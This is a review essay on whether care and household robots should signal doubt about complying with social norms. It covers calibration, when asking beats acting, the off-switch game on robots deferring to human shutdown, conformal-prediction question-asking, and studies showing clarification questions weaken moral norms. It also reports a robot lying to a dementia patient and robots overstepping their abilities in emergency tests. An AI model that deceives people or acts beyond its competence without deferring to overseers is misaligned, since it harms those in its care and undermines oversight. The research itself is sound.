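# Whether and how robots should signal uncertainty about whether their actions comply with norms

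## What a robot can be unsure about, and how it can show it

Robots work in homes, hospitals, shops and streets, where people expect them to follow many of the norms that people follow with each other, such as knocking before entering a bedroom, waiting in the queue and keeping a patient's health private. A robot often cannot tell whether its next action complies with those norms. It can then act anyway, refuse, ask someone, or show that it is unsure. Researchers in robotics, psychology and moral philosophy have studied parts of this problem, but few have run experiments on it directly. Most studies of robots that express uncertainty are about whether the robot has perceived something correctly or will succeed at a task, and their results may not apply to uncertainty about what is allowed.

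A robot's "doubt" is shorthand for a low estimate that the robot holds. The word implies nothing about feelings.

### Norms and norm compliance

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow the instruction and demand that other members follow it. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, including Malle, 2024) keeps both conditions but replaces "instruction" with "directive". "Directive" is the better word because a community can have a norm that nobody has ever spoken aloud.

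The demand separates a norm from a habit. People in line for coffee insist that others line up too, but nobody insists that others take milk, even though many people do. The definition doesn't require punishment, because a community might keep a norm so well that nobody ever has to enforce it. *NormGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can pick up unfamiliar norms, instead describes norms as sustained by social responses to violations. If norms can exist without sanctions, a lack of complaints about an action gives a robot weak evidence that the action is permitted.

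Malle, Bello and Scheutz use "norm compliance" only for an agent that knows both conditions and follows the directive because of them. A less demanding definition suits robots, because their motives are hard to establish. Under this definition, an action complies if it agrees with the norms that apply to it in its context.

Norms vary in strength and in how widely people share them. English has terms for different strengths, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden", and people largely agree on their order. When Malle, Bello and Scheutz asked people which norms hold in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, prevalence ranged from 94% for the most common norm to 21% for the eighth most common. Strength and prevalence usually rise together, though demand for a norm can stay strong after many people have stopped complying with it.

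A robot's confidence that an action violates a norm is separate from how strict the norm is. A robot can be certain that one action is mildly frowned upon and quite unsure whether another is strictly forbidden, and a person would want to treat those two cases differently.

### Five sources of doubt in one case

A man comes to the door of a patient's home and asks her care robot which medicines she takes. The patient has given the robot one instruction about her prescriptions, "you may tell my husband". This example is adapted from *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamic Social Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2025), which presents a planning system that checks a person's stated permissions and prohibitions before it acts.

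The robot may be unsure of the facts. The hallway is dark, and the man on its camera only loosely matches a photograph of the husband. The robot may also be wrong about which prescriptions are current. The rule clearly allows the husband to know, but doubt about whether this man is the husband still lowers the robot's confidence that it is permitted to answer. If the robot reports only that its confidence is low, people can't tell whether it is unsure who the man is or what the rule allows.

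Suppose the visitor is a nurse from the patient's clinic. The robot knows who he is but may not know which norm applies. Clinic staff may expect to share medication lists with each other, while household helpers keep quiet about them in front of guests. The right norm depends on whether the nurse has come on duty or as a friend, and on whether the robot counts as part of the care team. In the research by Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 95% of the prescriptions that people named were specific to one context, and context includes the place, the time, the event, the people present and the agent's own role. Recent tests of household robots examine how they handle this dependence on context. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a robot must let in a friend whom the residents expect but tell a delivery person nothing about the residents. *NormAct* (2026) covers norms of privacy and ownership, among others, and its main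 condition gives the robot's planner no hint that any norm applies. If a robot fails to notice a norm, it will be confident and wrong, so no signal of doubt can reveal the mistake.

Even when the visitor is the husband, the robot may be unsure what the norm demands. "You may tell my husband" might cover only the names of the drugs, or also the doses, or the illness behind them. The patient might have meant her husband and nobody else, or she might have mentioned him only because he was the first person she thought of. Olson and colleagues remove this uncertainty with a default rule. Their system treats anything it cannot prove permitted as forbidden, so a visitor whom no permission covers gets no answer. A robot built this way never registers a missing permission as a reason for doubt, because it already treats it as a "no".

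Sometimes people have not agreed on what a norm requires. Dietrich and colleagues (2023), in *What should a robot disclose about me?*, showed 155 people written scenes in which an older man's home robot could use personal information about him to get a visitor to help. Participants chose the most appropriate of four behaviours: a full statement (21% of choices), a vaguer statement (44%), a facial expression or symbol (18%) or no disclosure (17%). They were more willing to let the robot disclose information to family than to friends or slight acquaintances, but they did not all agree about any kind of relationship or information. They ranked health as the most sensitive topic, yet accepted its disclosure more readily than that of emotions or daily activities. Participants were judging imagined scenes online, but their answers suggest that a robot's low confidence about disclosure may reflect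 real disagreement among people, which more training on the same people's opinions would not remove.

Norms can also conflict. Suppose the visitor is a neighbour who has found the patient confused and has an ambulance crew on the phone. The robot would violate a norm of confidentiality by speaking and a norm of helping in an emergency by keeping quiet. Rosero and colleagues presented participants with a similar conflict. A woman with late-stage Alzheimer's asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years ago, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. Participants generally approved of the robot's behaviour, although it broke the norm of honesty. Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose that a robot in such cases follow the norm that people demand more strongly. This helps only if the robot can estimate the strength of both norms reasonably well.

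A robot can also be unsure which moral theory is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines "moral uncertainty" as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to morally relevant facts. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, in *Moral Uncertainty*, illustrate it with Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows everything relevant about what the money would do, but she does not know how strong her duties to distant strangers are, and so whether she is obliged to give it away. In the care-robot case, the visitor might be the patient's adult daughter, and the robot might have good evidence that telling the daughter would prevent a dangerous mix of drugs. A theory based only on outcomes favours telling her, but a theory on which nobody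 may override a patient's control over her own information forbids it. Better cameras and clearer house rules would not resolve that disagreement.

Normative uncertainty is doubt about which norm applies, what it demands, which norm prevails or which theory is right. Ordinary people seem to distinguish it from factual doubt much as philosophers do. Theisen's dissertation in moral psychology found that lay people's uncertainty about complex moral cases falls along two dimensions, which correspond closely to empirical and normative uncertainty. Engineers often merge the two. The design in *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) allows that the applicable norm, the context and the robot's reading of its own situation may each be unreliable, but it expresses the result as a single number.

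The merging is a problem because the remedies differ. The robot can find out who the visitor is by looking again or asking. The patient can explain what she meant when she gave permission, and a supervisor (a person with the authority to approve, correct or stop the robot) can rule on a conflict. Nobody in the house can settle the dispute between moral theories, though someone may have the authority to decide what the robot does in the meantime.

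A robot also needs some internal representation of a norm before it can be unsure about one. Malle, Bello and Scheutz raised this objection to learning methods that copy human behaviour or respond to reward. They argued that such a system can pick the "best" action but cannot tell a norm from a habit or recognise that two norms conflict. Language models have changed the situation since 2019, because their training text describes many norms. *NormGym* therefore uses 50 deliberately arbitrary norms, so that an agent cannot pass by recalling familiar conventions.

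### Forms, addressees and timing

An uncertainty signal is anything a robot says, shows or does to convey that its confidence is low. In the care-robot case it could take any of these forms:

| Form | What the robot might do |
|---|---|
| Hedged speech | Tell the visitor, "I may not be free to tell you that" |
| Stated number | Tell him, "I am 60% sure that I may answer" |
| Question | Ask him, "Are you her husband?", or ask the patient, "May I tell your brother?" |
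| Hesitating movement | Reach for the printed medicine list, slow down and draw back |
| Pause | Wait several seconds before it answers |
| Note to a supervisor | Message the nurse in charge that a visitor has asked and that the permission is unclear |

A clarification request is a question the robot asks a person before acting on an unclear command. Unlike the other forms, it lets the robot ask for the missing information as well as show that something is missing.

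A robot can use words or numbers to say what it is unsure about, but both have drawbacks. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (Bector, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that expressions such as "likely" and "almost certainly" match numerical probabilities only imperfectly. A displayed score avoids that problem, but the user has to look at a display and interpret a statistic, perhaps while their hands are full.

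A robot can show uncertainty through movement, without a display. *Dance2Hesitate* (2026) notes that people hesitate in order to negotiate right of way, soften a commitment or show that they are unsure, and roboticists have copied these gestures. Bector and colleagues describe a robot arm's motion by how far it commits towards or away from its goal and how much of its movement goes into checking. They used these measures to build trajectories for confidence, curiosity, hesitance, fear and inactivity. For every trajectory, people who watched videos of the arm chose the intended state more often than any other. The study concerned doubt about perception, and it shows that viewers can recognise the kind of state the arm is meant to express. But a visitor who sees the arm falter over the medicine list still cannot tell whether the robot is unable to read the label or unsure whether it has permission.

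Who receives the signal matters as much as its form. The patient is the robot's user and can extend or withdraw her permission. The visitor is a bystander. There is less research on bystanders, though *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (2025) reports a field study of how passers-by engage with an urban robot's uncertainty. The supervisor might be a nurse at the care company, or the patient herself. A message to one of these people need not reach the others, and in this case it often should not. If the robot asks the patient "May I tell him about your heart tablets?" in front of the visitor, he learns that she takes them.

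The timing of a signal affects what it can achieve. A signal before the action leaves the decision open but causes a delay. During the action, a signal helps only if the robot can stop, which is easy when it is moving an arm but hard when it is partway through a sentence. A signal afterwards lets the supervisor correct the robot's next decision, but it cannot make the visitor forget the list. Much of the evidence for early signals concerns task performance. Bector and colleagues cite work by van den Brule and others in which a robot's nonverbal warnings before poor performance gave people more appropriate expectations of it. That work concerns robots that might fail at their tasks, but a robot can perform its task perfectly and still break a confidence.

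### The robot's doubt and the observer's

A robot's own uncertainty is easily confused with people's uncertainty about the robot. *Understanding the Uncertainty Loop of Human-Robot Interaction* (Leusmann, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with a six-step loop. In three of the steps, the human understands the uncertainty that the robot expresses, is unsure about their own actions, and expresses that uncertainty. In the other three, the robot detects the human's uncertainty, is unsure about its own reading of the world, and expresses that uncertainty. The loop was designed for conversations in which a robot misreads a person. It does not include norms, but the same distinction applies to uncertainty about them.

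Suppose a neighbour watches from the garden as the robot reads out a list of medicines to a man she has never met. The robot has checked the man's identity and is confident that it may share the list, but the neighbour has considerable doubt. The robot can't relieve her doubt by reporting its own uncertainty, because it has none to report. It could help her by acting in a way that someone who sees only part of the scene can recognise as permitted, such as reading the list in the patient's presence. Choosing actions for this purpose is compliance signalling. The reverse case is more worrying, because a robot that is only about 50% confident that it may share the list may still speak in its usual steady voice, giving the neighbour no reason to step in.

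### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the robot's estimate of how likely an action is to be permitted, given as a probability or an interval. Calibration is how closely the robot's stated confidence matches how often its judgements prove right.

Suppose visitors ask the care robot twenty questions, and for each one it computes a confidence of 0.8 that answering is permitted. If the patient later reviews the log and finds that answering was permitted in sixteen cases, the robot is well calibrated at that level, because 16 out of 20 is 0.8. If she finds only twelve, the true rate is 0.6 and the robot is overconfident. If she finds twenty, it is underconfident and has hedged unnecessarily. With so few cases, a count of fifteen or seventeen would be weak evidence of miscalibration.

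A robot's confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. If a robot were always 80% confident that an action was permitted, and four in five of the actions it was asked about were permitted, it would be perfectly calibrated but would treat the husband and the delivery driver alike.

A robot's confidence applies to a single prediction, while accuracy is measured over many, so confidence is a reliable guide to accuracy only if someone has checked the calibration. Leusmann and colleagues are therefore too quick to write that a robot's uncertainty, unlike a person's, can be directly "measured", since it is just the prediction accuracy of an action. Calibration is harder to check for norms. A marriage certificate can show whether the robot was right that the man is the husband, but whether it was right that he may hear the doses depends on who judges. The patient, her husband and the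 participants in the study by Dietrich and colleagues might all mark the same log differently. How a robot could estimate its confidence about a norm is a problem for formal models of norms.

### Voiced doubt as evidence about the norm

A robot that says "I am not sure whether this box holds aspirin" does not change what is in the box, but norms depend more on what people hear about them. A norm exists because enough people follow it and demand it of each other, and people learn what it is from one another's words and conduct. Malle, Bello and Scheutz list four kinds of evidence that people use: explicit instructions, patterns of behaviour, the costs and benefits of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval. A voiced doubt about a norm resembles an explicit instruction because it is a statement about the norm, and it resembles disapproval because it expresses an attitude to an action, though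 a milder one.

When the robot tells the visitor "I am not sure whether I may read you her prescriptions", he learns that the robot is uncertain, but he may also conclude that the household has no settled rule about this. If the patient thinks only her husband may hear them, the robot has reported its own state accurately and misled the visitor about the norm. The handbook chapter *Norms* (2025) gives some reason to take this risk seriously, because it holds that people's beliefs about their community's norms are easier to change than their individual moral convictions. That claim concerns what people learn about other people, and experiments would be needed to find out whether listeners treat a machine's hesitation as the same kind of evidence. Hesitation could also mislead in the opposite direction. If the robot hesitates before telling the husband something his wife has already said he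 may know, he could think that she has changed her mind.

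## The case for disclosing low confidence

A robot can mislead people about a norm by hiding its doubt as well as by voicing it. Four arguments favour disclosure, though most of the researchers who made them were considering robots that misunderstand instructions or fail at tasks. Bector and colleagues note that a robot can be physically able to do something and still be unsure whether doing it is appropriate, so an argument for disclosing doubt about performance may not apply to doubt about norms.

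### Silence can imply assurance

When the care robot reads out a medicine list in its usual steady voice, the visitor will probably assume that someone has established that he is allowed to hear it. If the robot is only 55% confident that he is, its voice has given him a false impression, even though the list was accurate.

The closest published version of this argument concerns language models that answer factual questions. *I-CALM* (2026), a method for getting these models to withhold doubtful answers, draws on philosophical work about what a speaker must know before asserting something. It treats abstention as an obligation not to mislead others with a poorly supported claim.

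Acting is different from asserting, so the argument also needs the premise that observers take a robot's silence to mean its action is permitted. That is plausible if they know that the robot checks whether its actions are permitted and speaks up when it is unsure. If the robot has asked the patient about three visitors and then answers a fourth without asking, she can reasonably conclude that the fourth case was clear. People wouldn't draw that conclusion from the silence of a robot vacuum cleaner that never signals doubt. Voicing some doubts therefore makes a robot's silence more informative, and gives its designers more responsibility for that silence.

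The argument for disclosing low confidence is at least as strong for norms as for performance. If a robot grips a glass without warning that it might drop it, onlookers soon see the result. But if it shares a medicine list with a visitor without saying that it is unsure whether it may, nothing the visitor sees afterwards will show whether sharing was allowed. If it wasn't, the robot's apparent confidence may also lead the visitor to believe that the household discusses medicines freely.

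But people often act despite mild doubts about whether something is appropriate without announcing them, and nobody accuses them of deceit. The argument only covers doubts that would have changed what someone else did. The patient would probably have stopped the robot if she had known its confidence was 55%, but she might not have cared if it was 98%.

### People need to know when to trust the robot

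Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, argue that designers should aim for "justified trust", meaning confidence in a robot that has the capabilities people expect and communicates enough for them to understand its behaviour. People easily attribute thoughts and intentions to robots, which can lead them to overestimate what a robot can do. If a robot seems equally sure in easy and hard cases, a person can only rely on it in every case or in none. If it shows when it is unsure, she can leave the easy cases to it, such as dealing with her husband, and step in for the hard ones, such as when her brother calls.

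Mazzola and colleagues are concerned with capabilities, and they expect first-hand experience to help people correct their trust. But experience is a poor guide to whether a robot complies with norms. A patient, for example, may never find out that a robot told her brother about her illness, so she has no reason to trust it less. This makes her more dependent on the robot's own signals, but also makes bad signals harder to detect. A robot could overstate its confidence about privacy for months before anyone noticed. The argument therefore supports disclosure only if somebody has checked the robot's calibration.

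Disclosure can also cause problems. Mazzola and colleagues warn that overly transparent systems can overwhelm users, and that explanations generated by a language model may be convincing without reflecting how the robot reached its decision. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, found another problem when they recorded people talking to Pepper, a humanoid robot whose chest tablet displayed a transcript of what it had "heard". In the two video fragments they analysed in detail, participants at first treated something the robot said or did as fitting, but reinterpreted it as a failure after reading the transcript and seeing that the robot had misheard them.

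Two fragments about speech recognition cannot show how common this is, but norms may be especially vulnerable to it, because whether an act counts as a breach depends partly on how people interpret it. Suppose a robot tells the husband his wife's doses while its screen reads "permission: 72%". He may conclude that he should not know them, even though she wanted him to. The case for disclosure depends on whether expressing doubt brings people's trust closer to the robot's actual reliability, which experiments would need to test.

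### People can object before the harm

If a robot announces what it is about to do and says that it is unsure, the people who would suffer can stop it. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) describes a related case, in which a robot finds broken glass on the floor while a person in the house is on the phone. Warning her may interrupt her call, which violates a norm. The robot's planner adds up penalties for norm violations. Warning her and then leaving the glass where it is totals 103.96, with 3.96 for the possible interruption and 100 for the uncleared mess. Vacuuming up the glass, or ignoring it without a warning, would have a higher total, so the robot warns her. The example shows that a warning can justify a small breach of another norm. Because the robot is sure about the glass, the example does not show that a robot should warn people about its own doubt.

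An objection can change whether an action complies with a norm, as well as give the robot information. A bystander who shouts "you'll drop it" warns the robot of a physical risk, but a patient who says "don't tell him" also withdraws her permission, so the robot may no longer tell him. Many norms of privacy, property and touch protect a person who can waive the protection or insist on it, so giving that person a chance to speak is part of complying with the norm.

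The chance to object does little good if the robot signals its doubt to the wrong person. When it tells the visitor "I am not sure whether I may answer", the visitor has every reason to say "go ahead", and the patient, who has a reason to object, may be asleep upstairs. The case for disclosure therefore supports having the robot message the patient privately before it answers. If she has advanced dementia, a supervisor would have to object for her. Critics add that merely asking about a forbidden act can weaken the norm against it.

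### The robot can learn the norm from the answer

One line of work applied this argument to norms from the start. In *What am I allowed to do here?* (2020), the robot Pepper asks a human partner, in each new kind of place, which of its possible actions are obligatory, forbidden or permissible there. It stores the answers with an interval representing its uncertainty and can consult them before it acts. The first "yes" sets the interval to [1,1], the first "no" sets it to [0,0], and later answers adjust it.

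A robot needs people more for learning norms than for learning physical skills. It can practise picking up cups on its own, but it cannot learn through practice whether it may enter an occupied bathroom.

A norm belongs to a whole community, so one partner's "yes" is a sample of one. An interval of [1,1] after that single answer is far too confident because it leaves no room for doubt. With a personal permission, such as the patient saying that her brother may see the list, the robot needs no second opinion about what she permits, though she may have meant only this visit.

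### When asking pays

One objection to disclosing low confidence is that a robot that voiced every doubt would be useless, because almost every action carries some doubt. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, tested several ways for a robot arm to estimate its uncertainty about instructions. When the model reasoned step by step before rating its confidence, it often rated clear instructions as ambiguous, and some versions asked for clarification nearly every time.

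None of the four arguments requires a robot to ask every time, and a calculation shows when asking is worthwhile. Suppose the robot can act, refrain, or ask one person and follow her answer. Let p be the probability that the action is permitted, b the benefit of acting if it is, and h the harm of acting if it is not. Let q be the probability that the person answers correctly and c the value lost by asking. Refraining is worth 0.

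Acting without asking is worth pb − (1−p)h. If the robot asks and the action is permitted, the person approves it with probability q and the robot gains b. If the action is not permitted, she wrongly approves it with probability 1−q and the robot causes h. Asking is therefore worth pqb − (1−p)(1−q)h − c.

Subtracting the value of acting from the value of asking shows that asking beats acting when

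(1−p)qh − p(1−q)b > c.

The first term is the expected harm that the person's answer prevents. The second is the expected benefit lost when she forbids something that was allowed. Asking beats refraining when

pqb − (1−p)(1−q)h > c.

Take the care robot and a visitor who wants to know the patient's medicines. As an illustration, let b = 1, h = 10, c = 0.2 and q = 0.9. A wrongful disclosure is then ten times as bad as a helpful answer is good, and interrupting the patient costs a fifth of the benefit of answering. Nobody has measured these quantities. With these numbers, the options have the following values:

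| Confidence p | Act | Ask | Refrain | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −4.50 | −0.25 | 0 | Refrain |
| 0.80 | −1.20 | 0.32 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0 | Ask |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0 | Act |

The robot should ask when p lies between about 0.63 and 0.97, refrain below that range and act above it. If it could not ask, it should act only when p is above h/(b+h), which is about 0.91.

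The range depends on how strict the norm is. If people would only frown at a breach, h might be 1 instead of 10. The robot should then ask when its confidence is between 0.3 and 0.7, and go ahead at 0.8. A single confidence threshold for all norms would make it ask too often about manners and too rarely about keeping secrets.

The range also depends on whom the robot asks. Suppose p = 0.95 and the robot asks a temporary carer who barely knows the household, so that q = 0.6. Acting is still worth 0.45, but asking is now worth only 0.17. Asking would be worse than acting even if c were 0, because a "no" from this carer should lower the robot's confidence only to about 0.93, which is still above the 0.91 at which acting beats refraining. Asking is the best option for some values of p only when bh(2q−1)/(b+h) exceeds c. With these values of b, h and c, that requires q to be above 0.61, so asking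 this carer is never the best option.

The formula treats the answer as evidence about a fact that is already settled. This suits a question such as "Do the clinic's rules let nurses see this?", which the carer may get wrong. But when the robot asks the patient "May I tell your brother?", her answer makes the action permitted or forbidden. If she understands the question, q is close to 1, so the result does not justify ignoring her "no". Asking is most valuable when the person who answers has the authority to decide.

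Asking is worthwhile in more cases when the robot can reuse what it learns. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the answer is worth 0.14 for one visit and asking subtracts 0.2, so the net value is −0.06 and the robot should refrain. If the same answer also settles a second visit, asking once is worth 2 × 0.14 − 0.2 = 0.08, and the robot should ask. This calculation illustrates the fourth argument for disclosure, and it holds only if the norm is the same on both visits.

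The calculation is reliable only if p is accurate. A robot that computes a p of 0.98 will act without asking. If its judgements at that level are right only 90% of the time, acting is worth −0.1 on average, while asking is worth 0.51. The calculation also assumes that refraining does no harm, which is false when an ambulance crew needs the list.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reached a similar result while studying a different question. They wanted to know when a robot would have a reason to leave its own off switch working. In their game, a robot aims to maximise a person's utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is for her, but it is unsure what that utility is. The robot is considering one action and can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for her to either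 allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot's action is worth U to a person, and switching the robot off is worth 0. If she is rational and knows U, she lets the robot proceed when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. A robot that waits for her decision therefore gets U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative. Waiting is never worse than acting at once, which includes the bad cases, or than the robot switching itself off, which gives up the good ones. If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both.

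In the care-robot calculation, this is the case where q = 1 and c = 0. The advantage of asking over the next best option is then the smaller of pb and (1−p)h. At p = 0.8 these are 0.8 and 2, so asking gains 0.8. Asking gains nothing at p = 0 or p = 1, because a robot that is certain has nothing to learn from the person's decision. If it also expects her to make mistakes, it does better by deciding without her.

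The result needs strong assumptions about the person. She must know whether the action is good for her, understand what the robot proposes and choose accordingly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues relax this by considering a person who sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

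σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the person's approval responds to the action's value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the person is discerning, but not when the robot has good reason to be confident and the person overrides it almost at random. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

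In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence, so designers can't simply make it as doubtful as possible. More uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced its value to the person, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance between a robot too certain to defer and one too hesitant to be useful.

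Later versions change what the players know and how they choose. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the person and the robot see different parts of the situation, as when the patient upstairs cannot see who is at the door. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns over many steps when to act alone and when to ask. Its incentive to defer comes from the rewards it has learned, so it does not need built-in uncertainty about the person's goals.

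These games are about preferences, and a person's preferences can conflict with a norm. Suppose the patient tells the robot to read her sister's private diagnosis aloud to guests. A robot that follows the off-switch reasoning would announce its plan, receive her approval and violate the sister's privacy. The result carries over to norms only if the person deciding gives enough weight to the people the norm protects. Even then, it supports announcing a plan and waiting, which a robot can do without saying how confident it is.

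### Conformal prediction as a rule for asking

Neither calculation explains how a robot controlled by a language model can tell that it is unsure. Such models often produce wrong plans with high confidence. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addressed this problem with KnowNo, a system that became a standard reference point for robots that ask questions. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives a set of answers instead of a single one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer.

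KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a score between 0 and 1. These scores are not reliable probabilities, so Ren and colleagues set a cut-off using 400 example scenarios in which they had labelled the correct option. For a target success rate of 85%, the basic method picks the highest cut-off that the correct option's score reaches in at least 341 of the scenarios (401 × 0.85, rounded up). Ren and colleagues then adjust the cut-off so that the 85% guarantee holds with 99% probability over the choice of examples.

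In a new situation, the robot keeps every option whose score reaches the cut-off. If only one remains, it acts. If several remain, it asks a person to choose. Suppose the cut-off is 0.15 and someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. If the model gives the plastic bowl a score of 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both reach the cut-off, so the robot asks which one to use.

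The guarantee holds even when the model's scores are poor, because a weaker model produces larger sets and the robot asks more often. In kitchen tasks, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with Google's PaLM 2 and 86% with OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In a test where a real robot arm sorted toy food, KnowNo completed 74% of tasks, against 38% for a robot that never asked. It asked at 58% of steps, while a simpler method with a similar success rate asked at 72%. KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials, so people could hardly leave the robot unattended.

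The guarantee has conditions that matter more for norms than for table-top tasks. New situations must come from the same distribution as the calibration examples, and the person must answer faithfully. But a household's norms can change as soon as guests arrive or a holiday begins. The guarantee also covers only the average success rate, so if one request in twenty raises a privacy question, a robot could get all of those wrong and still succeed 95% of the time. And because the rule counts options without weighing the harm of a mistake, it does not make the robot more cautious about a serious breach than about a trivial one.

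KnowNo's most important limit is that it defines the correct option as the one the user intends, whether or not norms permit it. When the patient clearly wants her sister's diagnosis read aloud, only one interpretation remains, so the robot has no reason to ask. To make the method cover norms, someone would have to label the calibration examples by whether each action was permitted, and people might disagree about the labels. It is also uncertain how much a set of options helps the person being asked. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the link between conformal prediction's guarantees and what decision makers need is unclear.

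### From ambiguous instructions to safety rules

KnowNo's successors have mostly improved how robots ask about unclear instructions. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists methods that separate ambiguous tasks from difficult ones, or that revise a plan when one of its assumptions fails. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce smaller sets of candidate actions, so the robot asks less often. *CovNav* (2026), a system for robots that search for objects, uses conformal prediction to decide when to switch from quick answers to slower reasoning. More reasoning might help a care robot work out which house rule applies, but it would not reveal what the patient meant by "you may tell my husband". *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) returns to a simpler test, in which the robot asks whenever more than one object passes a probability threshold the designer has chosen.

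The system by Yuan and colleagues distinguishes between not knowing what someone wants and not being able to do it. It predicts the results of ten possible movements, describes them in words and adds the option "none of the above". If one movement remains in the conformal set, the robot performs it. If several options remain, the robot asks a question, such as which hole the user means by "my dominant-hand side". If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. In a task with a cup, people had to help for 6% of the robot's steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and intervened at will. A robot needs a similar distinction for norms, because it may be able to settle an unclear permission by asking but should refuse to do something clearly prohibited.

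*Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) adds safety rules. The robot retrieves worked examples of why certain actions were safe and appropriate, uses them to reason about the new case, and then applies conformal prediction. Knowing a rule can make a question unnecessary. For example, a robot told to "put a bowl in the microwave" need not ask which of two bowls to use if it knows that one is metal and that metal is unsafe in a microwave. Liang and colleagues also test instructions that are clear but unsafe, such as "place a metal bowl in the microwave". KnowNo's measure of success would miss this problem, because the robot has understood the user correctly.

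Researchers can assess a robot's confidence with three separate measures. The overask rate is the share of unambiguous tasks on which the robot is unsure. The overstep rate is the share of its confident choices that are wrong. The unsafe rate is how often it confidently chooses an unsafe action. Researchers could use the same measures for norms if they had cases that people had labelled as permitted or forbidden.

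Two systems go further towards handling rules. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) lets a robot execute an instruction, ask for clarification or reject it. It replaces the single uncertainty score with separate signals for ambiguity, hallucination and conflicts of meaning. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) turns general safety principles into specific rules for the robot's surroundings before it reads the instruction, so that the wording of a request can't influence them. One such rule is never to touch a person while holding a knife. The system then builds a goal from the legitimate parts of the request and checks the plan against the rules. This check protects against clear violations but doesn't estimate how likely an action is to be permitted.

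Current models are better at asking about unclear instructions than at recognising when a dangerous situation calls for help. In the simulated households of *LUDIUS*, the best models from six developers passed about 88% of the episodes with ambiguous instructions, where the robot must decide whether to act, wait or ask. They also follow unfamiliar norms when someone states them. Researchers reversed the customs in 11 episodes, for instance by having the robot serve children before elders, and 56 of the 57 runs that had passed under the original customs passed again. The robot was told the rule in these tests, so they do not show whether it would ask if nobody had mentioned one. In the safety episodes, which come closer to testing this, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 78% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 86%. Robots most often failed by trying to handle an emergency beyond their abilities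 without fetching a responsible adult who was at home.

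## The case for refusing or acting plainly instead of voicing doubt

The calculation of when a robot should ask a question includes only one drawback, the time and attention of the person who answers. Critics of disclosure argue that a question can also change what people think is allowed. They would have the robot refuse a doubtful command or act in a way that nobody could mistake for a violation. Most of the evidence about questions comes from one research group at the Colorado School of Mines.

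### Experiments on questions that assume permission

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, recruited 47 people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants imagined a robot with "rudimentary ethical training" in front of two computers, both important laboratory equipment. They rated how permissible it would be for the robot to destroy one of them, from 1 (completely impermissible) to 7 (completely permissible). They then imagined telling the robot to destroy "the computer" and hearing it ask whether they meant the one on the left or the one on the right. Afterwards they answered the same questions again.

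The average rating rose from 2.4 to 3.8. This is still below the scale's midpoint of 4, so on average participants leaned towards thinking the act wrong, but much less firmly than before. They also became more inclined to think that the robot considered the act permissible (from 3.1 to 4.6) and that it would obey the order (from 4.1 to 5.2).

People who answer the same question twice may change their answer because they think the researchers expect them to. Jackson and Williams (2018), in *Robot*, therefore ran a similar study with a control group. Of the 60 new participants, 31 read an exchange about destroying a computer, and the 29 in the control group read the same exchange with "inspect" in place of "destroy". Ratings rose more in the "destroy" group. A Bayes factor expresses how many times more probable the results are if the groups differ than if they don't. It was 107 for the participants'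 own judgement of the act and about 9,400 for their view of what the robot believed. Researchers usually call evidence decisive when the Bayes factor is above 100, though a Bayes factor doesn't measure the size of the effect.

*Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (Jackson and Williams, 2019) replaced the written story with videos of the humanoid robot Pepper. In the first video, a person asks whether a colleague's experiment is still running, and Pepper points to a computer and says it has been running all night. This gave viewers a reason to think the computers mattered. In the second video, the person tells Pepper either to inspect or knock over "the computer", and Pepper asks which one. The analysis covered 58 people, 29 in each group.

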